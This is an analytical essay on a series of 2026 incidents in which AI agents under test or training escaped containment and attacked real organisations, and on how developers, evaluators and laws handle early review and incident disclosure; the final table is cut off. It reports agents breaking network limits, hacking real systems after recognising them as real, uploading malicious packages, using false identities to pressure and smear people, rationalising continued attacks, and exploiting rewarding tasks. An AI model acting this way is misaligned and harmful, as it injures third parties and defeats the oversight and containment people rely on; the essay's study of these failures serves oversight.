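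METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which it needed because there was far too much material for three people to read. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note in the text. METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. Few investigators are this open about such pressure, though others probably feel it too.

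### Anthropic searches its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. They stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day they had found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations in three incidents. Irregular had built the test environments. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew.

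The most serious breach involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given a fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. In four runs the agent had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online and broke into it, gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. In each run the agent eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on.

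Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get into more of the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the agent had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026.

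In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The July search had missed the incident, and staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is fairly reassuring, although it relies on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by Claude models.

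Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had edited the evidence in the original transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted Mythos 5 from points in that transcript. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results without the preceding context were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

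Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The new experiments also weakened a hopeful finding from July that Anthropic's most recent model, the internal one, had stopped of its own accord. When researchers reran that model from points in its transcript, it continued the attack in most cases.

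Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards, but its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time in the replication tests. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

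METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. It has wider access than it had at OpenAI, including to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information.

### AISI's agents on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident from the same month. AISI did 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models to compare two simulated networks, and gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

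Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer, who refused the code. The agent then tried to discredit Demir from another false account, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which cites Reuters. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

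AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

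In its August report, AISI gave several reasons for the behaviour. The agents were persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe no solution existed within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to stay off real targets, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed to be told. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so faults in the test can't fully explain the behaviour. On 23 October, AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. Its title, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, emphasises the model's role more, as Anthropic's second assessment did.

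### Three ways for a limit to fail

The agents did similar things in all these cases, but they were able to reach the internet for different reasons. OpenAI had blocked direct access, and its agents defeated the block. Anthropic mistakenly thought its agents had no access. AISI had allowed access on purpose.

A reviewer would need a different check for each problem. Anthropic's was the easiest to find, because anyone could have found it by trying to open an outside website from the test machine. Anthropic lists checking every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

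The same check at OpenAI would have found nothing wrong, because the agents' machines had no direct connection. To find the weakness, someone would have had to attack the containment about as skillfully as the agents inside it could, and repeat the attack after every repair. The repairs in early July fixed the flaws OpenAI knew about, but the agents found others within days. Monitoring therefore matters more in a case like this, because a reviewer has to assume that some flaws will remain.

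AISI's internet access had no technical fault to find, so a reviewer would have had to ask who had approved open access, for which models, and when anyone had last reconsidered that decision. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

| Case | Stage | Why the limit failed | Who detected it | What review could have exposed beforehand (author's inference) |
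|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI message board and internet access, May | Training | Agents defeated it | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | Development environment: impossible tasks, and rewards for cheating |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Internal capability tests | Agents defeated it | Hugging Face first; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Containment, through repeated attacks on it; monitoring, through the handling of the June alert |
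| Anthropic's early Opus 4.6, January | Capability test in a partner's environment | Set up wrongly | Anthropic, in August | Containment: a check for internet access |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and internal model, from April | Capability tests in a partner's environment | Set up wrongly | Anthropic, in July | Containment: the same check |
| AISI's Mythos 5 and Sol runs, July | Outside evaluation | AISI granted access on purpose | A student and a maintainer saw the malicious code; AISI's security monitoring found the source | The evaluator's own permissions and monitoring |

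The categories overlap a little. OpenAI deliberately gave some of its training runs in May filtered internet access, and agents in one run used it to set up an unauthorised relay on Hugging Face's site. The table also shows that a review of only the developer's own systems would have been too narrow, because Irregular built the environments from which Claude escaped and AISI ran its own tests. An outside evaluator working with a powerful model whose filters are off needs containment as good as the developer's.

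Sorting by cause leaves out why the agents looked for ways around their limits. At OpenAI and Anthropic, part of the reason was that some tasks had no permitted solution. At AISI, a faulty prompt made a solvable task look impossible. Compared with most of what reviewers might do, it takes little effort to check that a task is solvable and correctly described before giving it to a very persistent agent. AISI is adding such checks, but they aren't always easy, because even the developers of a hacking benchmark may not know whether a particular flaw can be exploited.

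### What hindsight adds

The last column of the table makes wider review look more effective than it would probably have been. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had full access to the company's systems and had correctly worked out what the agents were doing, but the run continued. An outside reviewer with the same facts might also have let it continue, since nobody had yet seen a message board for agents lead to a break-in at another company. Reviewers would also have found oddities unrelated to any later breach. For example, OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the relay on Hugging Face's site in May to the July breach.

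OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI developed the current system after learning what to look for. Anthropic also tested its new monitors on its own incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but those that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. A reviewer reading the same reasoning might have believed it too, as Anthropic largely did in July.

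Reviewers who sample records would have had trouble finding the January incident, which Anthropic missed even when it was searching for exactly that kind of event. The case for wider review depends least on hindsight for the open internet connection, because checking whether Claude had internet access didn't require predicting what Claude would do with it.

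## Should review begin during training and internal use?

In January 2025, eighteen months before the break-in at Hugging Face, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that tests just before release come too late for some serious risks. A powerful AI model can harm people outside the company before it is released. Testing before sale suits cars, toys and medical devices because the main danger is to customers, who are not exposed until the product is sold.

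METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its public release. Someone could steal its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. Employees could misuse the model. And an agent could pursue goals nobody had given it, in training or while working for staff.

These risks begin at different times, but all three have usually been possible for some time before release. Theft is a danger as soon as the developer has a checkpoint worth stealing, and it is unusually hard to undo. A company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but the danger of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. Employees can misuse a model once they have access, and an agent can exceed its instructions from the first training task that gives it tools. Tests at release still help with harms that begin then, such as customers using the model for cybercrime, so METR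 wanted to keep them. It also asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

The incidents of 2026 all involved agents exceeding their instructions. They provide no evidence of how often employees misuse unreleased models, and very little about theft. The argument for reviewing those two risks still depends on reasoning about who would have motive and opportunity.

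### From prediction to experience

The idea of reviewing training predates 2025. In August 2024, AISI wrote that a safety case could cover a "training or deployment context". Two months later, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which included training and fine-tuning it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' written policies also included plans for evaluations during training and conditions for halting development.

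Apollo Research published a report on internal deployment by Stix and colleagues in April 2025. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite it for the risk that a model could exploit its privileged access to weights and training systems, or scheme towards goals its developer doesn't want. They also cite its proposals for regular reporting and outside oversight. In December 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cited Apollo's report as support for the same three risks that METR had listed.

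These were all predictions, but AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, reported that progress in AI had already outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI had learned some of this first-hand in July, when its own agents attacked real people.

### What an early reviewer would examine

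A reviewer could start with the decision to begin a training run. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test agents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance advises organisations to carry out a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and to start or resume only when leadership is satisfied. A reviewer could request the assessment and ask who accepted it and what they knew at the time.

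Decisions to resume deserve at least as much attention. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, when its incident-response leaders did not know about the agents' first message board. A reviewer could have asked whether the people in charge knew what had happened during the first escape, even without foreseeing the second.

The next things to review are the rewards and tasks used in training, because they can reward cheating, as some did at OpenAI. A reviewer could sample the tasks, check that they can be solved without breaking the rules, and read the highest-scoring attempts to see how the agent earned its score. A reviewer who saw only the finished model would have to guess these things from its behaviour.

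A reviewer could also list each internal agent's permissions. The US guidance recommends least-privilege access, meaning that each agent gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that looks for faults in a training run may need to read the run's logs, but it probably doesn't need to copy the weights. The National Law Review notes that the guidance treats copying weights and running a model where nobody is monitoring it as particular concerns.

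Before giving a model to staff widely, a developer can test it or try it with a small group. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal deployment, according to Charnock and colleagues. This is a real check, but 24 hours is short for an agent that can work for days. A reviewer would want to know what Anthropic tested in that time and what result would have delayed the rollout.

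Limited internal use can work as a test. It revealed failures in a long-running OpenAI model that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI explained that persistence helps such models solve hard problems but also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. Short evaluations give them fewer of those chances.

Finally, a reviewer would look at how the company protects the weights, including where it stores checkpoints, who can copy them and whether it has encrypted them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI began adding stronger protection and encryption during Astra's development. Someone could have stolen checkpoints before then, so a reviewer would also ask how OpenAI had stored them.

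### Fifteen questions about internal models

Some laws and codes already require developers to report on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues found that the rules they examined, including California's and the EU's, don't specify what the reports should contain. They propose 15 questions and prioritize four, because these offer a lot of benefit for little burden or risk to the company.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Priority |
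|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, such as whether they belong to the same family | |
| Capabilities | Scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research | |
| Capabilities | The share of computing for running models internally that goes to these models | |
| Capabilities | Broad differences in ability from public models, such as a jump in hacking skill | Yes |
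| Usage | The kinds of tasks the models do | |
| Usage | How long they usually work without human steering: seconds, minutes, hours or days | |
| Usage | The share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how | Yes |
| Safety mitigations | The safeguards in place, such as monitoring, logging and human approval | Yes |
| Safety mitigations | How the developer has tried to defeat its own safeguards | |
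| Safety mitigations | Scores on tests of misalignment and of how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning | |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, such as a model changing its own weights | |
| Governance | Rules for employees, and channels for reporting incidents | |
| Governance | The worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and its planned responses | Yes |
| Governance | How it reviews and updates its practices | |
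| Governance | Roughly how many employees have access, and at what level of seniority | |

The questions cover models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the company's own AI research or infrastructure. Apollo's earlier report counted a system as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company could use it, but Charnock and colleagues include models that customers can also use. This seems right, because a released model that writes training code could corrupt the next model just as an unreleased one could.

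They prefer a separate periodic report to an extra section in the system card, because the card would leave out internal work unrelated to the model being released. A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. A quarter with little change would need only a short update.

The list would not have covered some of what went wrong in 2026. The internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was being tested, not doing research for OpenAI, so it might not have counted as a model doing privileged tasks. The list also includes questions about which employees can use a model and which uses the company prohibits, but none directly about which systems the agents can reach. A sixteenth question about permissions would help, because agents may still be technically able to do what the company prohibits.

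Answers are also hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside could check. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because written statements create a record that regulators can use later. That seems optimistic, since a false statement only hurts the company if someone finds evidence against it. More promisingly, they note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of internal deployment risks.

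### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's formal commitments on early review have grown. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models that reached the Critical level. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, said that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described a three-stage process in which a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

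| Stage | What happens | What OpenAI relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes | Mostly containment and monitoring, because the model's alignment is still uncertain |
| Internal deployment | Employees use the model for practical work | More on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system |
| External deployment | The model becomes available more broadly | The same, with wider access to protect |

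At each stage, OpenAI asks whether its protections as a whole are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. This is more useful than assessing the model alone, because the same agent is much more dangerous with access to the company's code than in a sealed sandbox. A model that passed one review may therefore need another if OpenAI gives it new permissions.

The process depends heavily on OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. An outside reviewer would want to know which decisions the group reviews and how often those are rejected.

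A review between stages also can't prevent harm within a stage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in what OpenAI now calls the research stage, and a review at the end of that stage would have come after the attack. To prevent something similar, OpenAI would need to review a run before it starts and keep checking during it.

### Safety cases before training runs

OpenAI's September proposal for safety documentation during frontier reinforcement learning addresses that earlier decision. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, this documentation would draw on alignment training, containment and monitoring.

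For alignment, the developer would use agents and manual review to clean up the training tasks, and would adjust the scoring to penalise models that exploit the test environment. It would track how often the model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds for blocking. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to write reasoning that pleases the grader, and monitors would learn less from reading it.

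For containment, the developer would have checkpoints from its own training runs attack the sandboxes and every service the model could reach, and would then fix the weaknesses they found. For monitoring, it would store transcripts where nobody could edit them, and an alert would page a member of staff and pause the run automatically. If the alert of 27 June had paused the run automatically, OpenAI's staff would have had to justify restarting it rather than stopping it.

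These measures are better than general promises because a reviewer can check most of them, such as whether the transcripts are in uneditable storage. It is much harder to show that the measures together make a training run safe. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

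The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

### Training runs that stopped

In 2026 OpenAI showed that a company can choose to halt frontier training. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes a wider stop that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Many workloads involving Astra or cyber research also remained paused. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the Astra workloads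 had to move fully to the new security standard before they could resume.

Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

Then, on 20 September, a research model in training exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. The August measures had not closed every route out. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This response was much stronger than in June, when the company let the run continue. The 35-second stop system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* should make such stops easier to carry out.

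Anthropic also halted its cyber evaluations in July, and AISI paused its highest-risk ones after its own incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says AISI resumed most of its evaluation work once it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them.

The early August pause in work on Astra is probably the best evidence for early review gates, because test results prompted it and Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The September stop and the stops at Anthropic and AISI followed accidents, so they show that organisations can react to a problem, but not that a review would have caught it first.

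In every case, the organisation doing the work decided when to stop, what to fix and when to start again. OpenAI could have set easier requirements or ended a pause sooner, and no outsider could have prevented it. The pauses show that stopping a frontier training run can be practical, but we can't infer from them what a company would do if it disagreed with a reviewer, or if a competitor were about to overtake it.

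### Objections to a wide scope

Someone could accept that harm can start early and still want outside review to cover only the finished model. METR grants that this would make sense if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption. There are also practical objections to earlier review, some much stronger than others.

Early review takes time and money. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a quarter of the projects in production engineering had stopped for a time so that engineers could concentrate on security. But those engineers were securing systems, which OpenAI needed to do with or without a review. For reporting alone, Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. They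 didn't study how much staff time or money this would require, so reporting could take more than they expect.

Delay is a bigger problem for a company that accepts it alone, because its competitors can carry on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for shared safety standards. A common requirement for frontier developers would remove much of the disadvantage, though companies subject to it would still be at a disadvantage to developers in countries that didn't adopt it.

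Trade secrets are a serious concern because competitors would most like to see the details of training. Publishing how monitors work could also help attackers, or a misaligned model, to evade them. And if a company disclosed that it had shifted much of its computing to internal research, its rivals might feel pressure to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators under confidentiality agreements. Some information could become public after a delay. This deals with most of the problem, but the public has to trust regulators and evaluators who can't show their evidence. A company would also still be exposed to a regulator who dislikes what it reads, but that is not a good reason to withhold the information.

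It would be more troubling if paperwork replaced measurement. A hacking test is more likely to embarrass a developer than a description of its procedures is. Disclosure rules could even discourage companies from looking for weaknesses, since they would have to report any they found. Charnock and colleagues raise this risk themselves, and they also warn that a company might point to a competitor's weaker practices to justify its own.

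A reviewer can test a development environment as well as a model. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. A reviewer could ask for the results of those attempts or run similar ones. Apollo's work at OpenAI likewise tests specific claims about training. Early review would be much weaker if it consisted only of reading documents, and a developer shouldn't be able to substitute a safety case for tests of the finished model.

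Time and expertise are still scarce. Apollo had only three days with Astra before release, and evaluators who spend months on training environments have fewer hours for models. METR wanted early measures to get more attention because people had neglected them, but it did not suggest cutting capability tests to make room for them.

Early review also lacks agreed standards. The US guidance would let a run start when leadership is satisfied, but executives at two companies could be satisfied by very different evidence. AISI hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, so it doesn't think those standards exist yet. This is a strong argument against making a company's right to train depend on a reviewer's overall judgement, but reviewers can still ask factual questions. They don't need an international standard to find out whether a test machine can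 open an outside website, or who can copy the weights. It is much harder to tell whether training has made a model deceptive, but reviewers could report what they find without certifying an answer.

### Government's part

The remaining objection is that early review could give governments control over research. An official who can block a training run can also favour one company, demand changes for political reasons or stop a project out of excessive caution. METR compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society requires strict security long before deployment. That comparison supports rules on security more clearly than official approval of each experiment. Outside review also doesn't have to involve approval. AISI, for example, says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

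Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026). They are mainly concerned with AI systems that automate AI research, much of which happens through internal deployment. They are unsure whether slowing that research would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly, so they look for measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small. They say a measure should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, have little downside or bring clear benefits regardless, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. It should also avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that is likely to be misused.

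They want companies to share scientific information about how AI is progressing and how much of their own research they have automated, but they don't want the law to require it. They do want Congress to legislate on how companies manage the risks of automated research, incident reports, whistleblower protection and publishing the principles that models are trained to follow. They point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, under which developers would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

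Fist and colleagues also answer the objection about trade secrets. They think the main frontier companies in the US and China probably already know most of the industry-wide technical measures, so publishing them would change little. They argue that the public interest in details of how far a particular company has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. They make an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about.

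If slowing down became necessary, they would first define the level at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that passed that level would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This is less drastic than a ban on training and, unlike any of the 2026 pauses, would put the decision about when to act partly outside the company.

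Transparency alone is not enough, because an honest report can be wrong. Until its search in late July, Anthropic would have reported in good faith that Claude had no internet access during its tests, and an official in Washington reading that report could not have noticed the mistake. A legal duty to report would need to come with at least some direct checks of the systems described.

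## What should be disclosed after an incident, to whom and how soon?

Companies usually develop a new model with most of the same training systems, monitoring tools and staff as the last one, so past incidents are evidence about the next release. If agents got past a company's network limits in May, a reviewer in September can ask whether the company has fixed them, and check by trying to get past them again.

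A record of incidents also lets a reviewer check a developer's claims against what happened. Anthropic, for example, mistakenly believed that Claude was offline during its hacking tests. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's AI law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Incidents are especially useful for that verification because a company can't select its control failures the way it selects its tests.

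Disclosure can mean telling the people whose systems an agent entered, telling a government, or telling the public. Victims need to know so they can fix the vulnerability and check their own records, while a government can look for patterns across companies. Public disclosure lets outside researchers examine what was reported. A company may tell one of these groups promptly and another very late.

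### Control incidents and near-misses

The US guidance of October 2026 defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies, controls or measures can be explicit or implied, but their purpose must be to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

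The OpenAI agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May was probably a near-miss. The escape later that month was a control incident even if it harmed no outsider.

The October definition applies as soon as an agent breaks a significant limit, whether or not it causes harm, so an incident can be recorded before anyone gets hurt. Five months earlier, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), by two officials at the US standards institute NIST, had proposed a category of "AI-induced incidents" that covered only events in which an AI system caused harm.

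The National Law Review distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or the information on it, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem. One event can be both, like the July break-in, which was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. But an agent could also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making a payment or moving machinery without permission, and a company's ordinary security procedures might not cover that.

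An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, or acts on a secret trigger that someone trained into the model, its actions count as instructed under the guidance. This separates attacks on agents from cases where an agent departs from its task on its own.

The distinction is hard to apply in the first hours of an investigation. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article, sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, which points out that investigators often don't know an agent's intent at that stage. They have its credentials, its permissions and a log of its actions. It would be sensible to treat an event as a control incident until evidence of an attacker turns up.

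Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case is also awkward because Anthropic had, in a sense, instructed the attack. It had told the agent to attack a fictional company, and a real company had the matching web address. But nobody had told the agent to continue once it recognised that the system was real.

### Victims, government and public

The last three of the guidance's ten practices deal with disclosure. Under Practice 8, a developer should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that weren't the final target. It should give their security staff timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with other companies involved, such as the firms that supply test environments.

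Practice 9 covers disclosure to government. The developer should first meet its legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It should then voluntarily send AI-specific information, including near-misses, to CAISSI and the National Security Agency's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them. A reviewer needs that explanation because a description of a server flaw doesn't show why an agent looked for one.

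Under Practice 10, developers should share details with the public where appropriate and as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The developer decides what is appropriate and feasible. The guidance also recommends publishing the measures taken and any lessons useful to the rest of the industry, according to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

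An executive at the security company Mitiga complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, while the victims usually do neither. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, though the executive's own tally is probably over 80. About half the incidents reached an outside party. As a security vendor, Mitiga has an interest in making this complaint, but the Medicare case supports it.

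### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute, it hacked a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

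Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government later released, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.

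Services Australia didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email.

TechRadar puts the delay before OpenAI's email at 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, it was 83 days. About eight weeks passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and another four before it told the agency. Better monitoring would shorten the first eight weeks, but the last four depended on how quickly OpenAI chose to act.

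Those four weeks are harder to excuse. OpenAI was working through an enormous number of records and needed to be sure of its facts, but Services Australia could have shut the portal without a complete explanation. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The form of the notice probably also slowed the response. OpenAI presented it as a report of a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia began by checking whether the vulnerability was real. An email titled as notice of a break-in and sent to a named official might have got a faster response. Australia's government also took several days to pass the news upwards, a delay that no rule for developers would have prevented.

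Once officials knew about the breach, they worried that OpenAI would make it public first. On 18 September a ministerial staffer noted news reports of OpenAI's disclosure targets of six business days for incidents that were ready to disclose and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. Services Australia's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to make the breach public unless both sides consented. Albanese then announced it.

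Services Australia also searched its own logs to see whether the agent had done anything OpenAI hadn't described. This is one of the few ways to check a developer's account against records that neither the developer nor its agent controls. Companies typically keep such logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar, so a victim following that practice would have had about a week left to check them when OpenAI's email arrived. Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May, and logs kept for 90 days would have been gone by then.

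### What counts as an incident in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The definitions, as Counsel Stack reproduces them, cover four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
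- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from one of the listed causes, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Otherwise, a developer might have to report a successful deception test as though it were an accident.

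The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the Counsel Stack text of the reporting rules. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, uses the same four categories. Developers generally have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), so it did not apply to either case.

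The EU's rule is broader. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). Companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show how they will comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter.

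Under the code, developers may have to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office within two days of becoming aware of it. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The longest deadline for an initial report is 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

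| Rule | Time limit | Hugging Face, July | Medicare portal, June |
|---|---|---|---|
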